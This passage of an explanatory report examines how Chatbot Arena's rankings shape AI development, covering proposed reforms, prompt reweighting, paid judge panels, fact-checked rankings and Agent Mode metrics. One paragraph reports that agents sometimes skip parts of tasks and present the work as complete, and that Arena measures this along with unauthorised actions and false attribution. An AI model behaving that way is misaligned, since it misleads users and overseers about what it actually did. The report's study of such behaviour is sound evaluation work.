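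Because the companies also pay attention to coding, agent and science tests, Arena is only one of several influences on their models. That doesn't by itself show that models are developing broadly, but the influences can partly cancel out. Suppose change A gains 3.0 points on Arena and loses 2.0 on a test that resembles office work, and the developer considers only these two results. With equal weights, the change still looks worth making, by half a point. If Arena's weight falls below 40%, the developer will reject it. The companies know roughly what weights they use, but they don't publish them.

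## Ways to weaken the loop

Most proposals for weakening the loop would change Arena's rules or how it computes rankings, though developers could also do a lot themselves. The best-known proposals come from Singh and colleagues, who sent Arena five recommendations before publishing their study and described all five as urgent and easy to implement.

### Five recommendations and what Arena did with them

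The table compares the recommendations with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as it stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant | Not adopted |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per developer | Several variants allowed, if the system can handle them | Not adopted |
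| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas, only examples of reasons for retiring a model | Not adopted |
| Favour battles between models whose relative strength is least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments | Adopted in part |
| List every retired model | A public list | Adopted |

Publishing every score would do the most to expose best-of-N selection. A reader who knew that a developer had tested ten variants, and how far apart their scores were, could estimate how much of the winner's lead came from luck. The developer would still release the variant that suited Arena best, so the model would be just as tuned to the volunteers. Rivals would also learn how many candidates a company had and how good they were, and some companies would probably move their early tests to paid panels that keep results secret. Arena could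 partly avoid these problems by waiting until a model is released, then publishing only the number of variants and their scores.

A cap on variants would reduce the gain from selection. With the spreads assumed earlier for private testing, the best of three variants leads the average variant by about 15 points, while the best of 27 leads by 36. But the suggested limit is three variants at once, so a developer could still test 27 in nine successive batches. Singh and colleagues want the cap combined with publication of all scores, which would at least reveal the batches. Even three variants give a developer plenty of data, as Cohere's own test showed.

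A newer Arena service, AutoEval, could make a cap less effective. It launched on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. AutoEval replaces the volunteers with a reward model trained on millions of their votes, and it ranks a model in under an hour. In a test on more than 40 models, it identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a live test. If Arena allows this for unreleased models, a developer could try a hundred variants on the reward model and enter only the best three in the live test.

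Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30% of each group. Each group would keep its current share of the models, so the balance wouldn't shift further towards proprietary models, but the existing imbalance would remain. Arena might also have to retire a good proprietary model while keeping a weaker open one, and visitors would see more poor answers.

Arena's rule on sampling has become vaguer. In April 2026, Arena said its adjustments included, for example, showing new and leading models more often. The October policy drops this example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience", so Arena may have stopped favouring leading models or may only have stopped saying so. Even under the rule that Singh and colleagues prefer, a company that releases a model every month would keep getting extra traffic, because new models have the most uncertain scores.

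The public list of retired models lets outsiders check whether Arena retires open models faster than proprietary ones. In April 2026 Arena also released the full history of its published rankings, which researchers could use to compare models' scores at launch with their scores a few months later. If luck in private tests raises launch scores, models that Arena marked as preliminary should fall more than others. Researchers still wouldn't know how many variants each developer had rejected.

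Ending developers' ability to choose a public model's system prompt could also help, although Singh and colleagues didn't ask for this. Arena may have already done so, because its October policy omits the sentence that allowed the practice.

### Changing the mix of prompts

None of the five recommendations changes what the volunteers ask, but Arena does correct for the most extreme repetition. In July 2025, it strengthened its system for removing duplicates, which uses a hash (a short code computed from a text) to count how often each prompt appears. The system keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which visitors try to find out which model they are talking to, which account for less than 4%.

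A developer therefore now gains less from perfecting its model's answer to "hi". But a prompt that recurs five times a month probably falls below the threshold, and an ordinary hash treats two wordings of the same riddle as different prompts. The filter also affects only the scores, because the developers' servers have already received every repeated prompt.

Separate rankings let readers ignore the overall mix of prompts. In November 2025 Arena introduced eight occupational categories, including law and medicine, and a ranking based on "expert" prompts, which it selects for depth of reasoning and specificity. A hospital can now look up the medical ranking instead of relying on an average in which a third of the votes are on software prompts.

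These rankings are less precise because they use fewer votes. By the rough method used earlier, a model with 10,000 votes has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, so the same model would have about 550 expert votes and a margin of about 30 points. More rankings also give each developer more chances to come first in one and advertise only that result.

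Someone who wants a single score for a different population can reweight the battles, as survey researchers do when their sample contains too many people of one kind. Each battle in category *k* gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{t_k}{a_k}$$

where $t_k$ is the category's share of the target mix and $a_k$ its share on Arena. Suppose software makes up 33% of Arena's votes and 5.3% of the target, the share of technology and software in *ThoughtTrace*. Software battles get a weight of about 0.16 and all others about 1.41. A model that wins 60% of its software battles and 45% of the rest has an overall win rate of about 50% on Arena. Reweighting reduces it to about 46%, which moves the model from level with its typical opponent to about 29 points behind.

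Arena already weights battles by how often the models in them appear, so weighting them by topic too should be easy, but its changelog doesn't mention topic weights. Outsiders could try them with the code and votes that Arena publishes.

The result becomes less precise as the target moves further from Arena's mix. If legal requests make up 1% of Arena's prompts and 20% of the target, each legal battle counts 20 times, and 10,000 votes are only about as informative as 2,150 equally weighted ones. Somebody also has to choose the target, and companies that would fall in the ranking have a reason to dispute it. Publishing several scores, such as one for everyday use and one for office work, would make that choice less important.

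Weighting can't supply requests that nobody makes on Arena. If a category's share on Arena is zero, the formula divides by zero and there are no votes to weight. A contract that exceeds the site's length limit, for example, never appears in a battle. Reweighting also works only if Arena's prompts in each category resemble the target's. If most legal prompts come from students with exam questions, counting them 20 times won't show how well a model drafts a lease.

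A method called Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids fixed categories. Arena's *How It Works* lists it among the team's research papers, at the 2025 edition of the machine-learning conference ICML. It trains a language model on Arena's votes to read a prompt and predict how strong each ranked model will be on that prompt. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i(x) - \theta_j(x))}}$$

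which is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths $\theta$ that depend on the prompt $x$. A law firm could run the method on 1,000 of its own requests and average the predicted win rates to get a ranking for its own work. Arena's model router, Max, has a related purpose. Arena launched it in February 2026 to send each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well.

The predictions depend on Arena votes about requests similar, though not necessarily identical, to the firm's, so they become less reliable the less the firm's work resembles what volunteers ask. They also predict the preferences of Arena's voters, which may differ from a lawyer's.

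AutoEval has the same limitation. Arena can choose which prompts the reward model judges, so it could include long contracts. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval and live scores for models released after April 2026, when the reward model's training data ended. But AutoEval takes its prompts from live battles, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward model would judge a kind of request that no volunteer has submitted.

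### Recruiting the judges

Organisers can also recruit people to compare models. Scale AI runs a ranking called SEAL Showdown, and Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, runs one called HUMAINE. An organiser who knows participants' ages and occupations can set quotas, so that hobbyists don't cast most of the votes just because they visit most often. Organisers can also pay participants to spend long enough on each answer to check the facts.

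People still decide whether to join a paid panel. Someone with free time and a need for extra money is more likely to join than a busy surgeon, and a quota for doctors would not make the doctors who join typical of their profession. Participants who have to write a prompt to get paid may make one up, while Arena volunteers wanted to see the answer. Recruiting a panel therefore replaces one selection bias with another, although the organiser can describe the new one better and partly correct for it.

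Changing the judges may not remove the advantage of models tuned for conversation. In Scale AI's March 2026 ranking, the chat version of GPT-5.2 tied for first and the medium-reasoning version came 11th. The chat version of GPT-5 came 8th and the medium-reasoning version 24th. The reasoning versions may have lost votes for other reasons, such as slower answers. The ranking covered only 26 models, with roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes each.

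Scale and Prolific both have commercial interests in these rankings. Scale sells developers feedback produced by contractors. If those contractors also vote in SEAL Showdown, developers who buy the feedback will be training their models on the tastes of Scale's judges, which would recreate Arena's loop on another site. Prolific sells access to its participants, so it benefits if people see its panel as the best judge of AI models. Neither company is clearly more neutral than Arena, but a model that did well with all three crowds would probably suit a wide range of people.

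### Checking the facts

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines their votes with automated fact-checking. The fact-checking counts a claim as factual if credible online sources support it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could verify. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. If the averages for the two answers are $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$, answer A receives a partial win of

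$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how much a given difference counts. With an invented $T$ of 0.15, averages of 0.95 and 0.80 would give A 73% of a win. Arena then finds the ratings that best fit the votes and the fact checks together, by minimising

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings fit one kind of result, and the weight $w$ is 25% by default.

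Arena has checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. Answers in text battles contained five claims on average, and 87% were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers. Truthfulness and popularity had only a weak positive correlation. As Arena put more weight on facts, OpenAI's and Grok models generally rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. This is good evidence that a model can please voters without being especially accurate, although the AI that checked the claims also makes mistakes.

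The adjusted ranking gives developers a reason to improve accuracy, but probably a weak one for now. Arena leaves the adjustment off by default, and readers have to find it in the ranking's filters. Companies that want publicity will usually quote the standard ranking.

The factual part of the scoring rule also makes it safest to say nothing checkable. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer loses when the claims are false overall but only ties when they are true. Arena relies on the votes to penalise empty answers, which should work when the factual part has a weight of 25% but might not at much higher weights.

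### Measuring longer work

Agent Mode, launched in June 2026, covers work that rarely appears in two-answer battles. In one week, Arena (2026) recorded 160,480 tasks, including code writing (17.5%), research (10.8%) and document creation (9.1%). About 32% of sessions had at least 128,000 tokens of input in the final turn, compared with Arena's old prompt limit of roughly 3,000.

Arena assigns models to sessions at random and compares the outcomes. With $K$ models and an outcome $Y$, such as whether the user approved the work, model *m*'s effect is

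$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E[Y \mid j]$$

If users approve 62% of one model's tasks and the average across all models is 55%, that model's effect is +7 percentage points. Without random assignment, people with the hardest tasks might choose the strongest model, which would make it look worse than it is.

The first version of the ranking averaged five signals. Three came from users: their final approval, their praise or complaints, and whether they accepted the model's corrections. The other two measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands and how often it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

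Two of these signals had a fault that a developer could have exploited. The correction score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. The score for failed commands likewise ignored sessions without failures. Arena changed both scores in the autumn of 2026 so that getting things right the first time counts.

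Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes skip part of a task and present the result as complete. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index to measure this behaviour, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution, across 90,000 sessions with 27 models. A developer that taught its agent to hide failures might gain user approval but should lose points on the index.

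Agent Mode's users are still self-selected, and writing and debugging code make up about 26% of their tasks, but developers now have several targets instead of one average. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) is one of three agent rankings, alongside knowledge work and chat, and it also lists costs. On 22 November the leading model cost a median of $33.11 per task, while a model that scored about 300 points lower cost $0.22. A developer can therefore attract customers with good value without having the highest score.

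### What developers can do themselves

A developer can reduce its dependence on Arena by training on prompts from several sources, running some tests that don't resemble Arena, and reporting those results alongside the Arena-like ones. Nvidia came close to this with Nemotron 3 Nano. It mixed two sources of chat prompts and published the model's weaker result on longer conversations beside its strong one on Arena-Hard-v2, so readers could see a possible weakness that they would have missed with an Arena score alone.

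In October 2026 Arena published a recipe for image models that combines preferences with rubrics, which are lists of explicit requirements. If a prompt asks for three red apples, a rubric can require the right number and colour, regardless of what voters think of the lighting. Arena trained on five million votes and raised a model called FLUX.2-dev to second place in its live ranking. This is direct evidence that training on Arena's votes can raise a model's rank there, at least for images, although the rubrics may have contributed. But a high rank on Arena can't show whether the rubrics protected qualities that its voters overlook.

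Developers can also check a reward model before using it to train a chatbot. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 labelled preference pairs from Arena and a separate set of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers whose correctness a developer can verify. A reward model that predicts Arena votes well but often prefers wrong answers would do badly on the second set.

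Tests of the finished chatbot should include tasks that Arena leaves out, such as working with customers' long documents. They also need a judge other than the reward model used in training. An AI judge from the chatbot's own company is risky, because Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Good tests are also expensive, because reliably detecting a two-point drop from a success rate of about 50% takes nearly 10,000 tasks for each version of a model, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

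The results also need enough weight in the developer's decisions. Of the three changes compared in the previous section, a rule against any loss on long documents would exclude A, but a team that then went by Arena's average would still choose B over C. Even if the team weighted Arena's result and the office's equally, B would win narrowly, by 2.7 points to 2.55. The team would choose C, the better change for the office, only if the office's result made up more than about 54% of the total.

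If engineers consult the same private test every week, they will gradually tune the model to that test too. They can limit this by setting aside some of its tasks until the final decision on a release.
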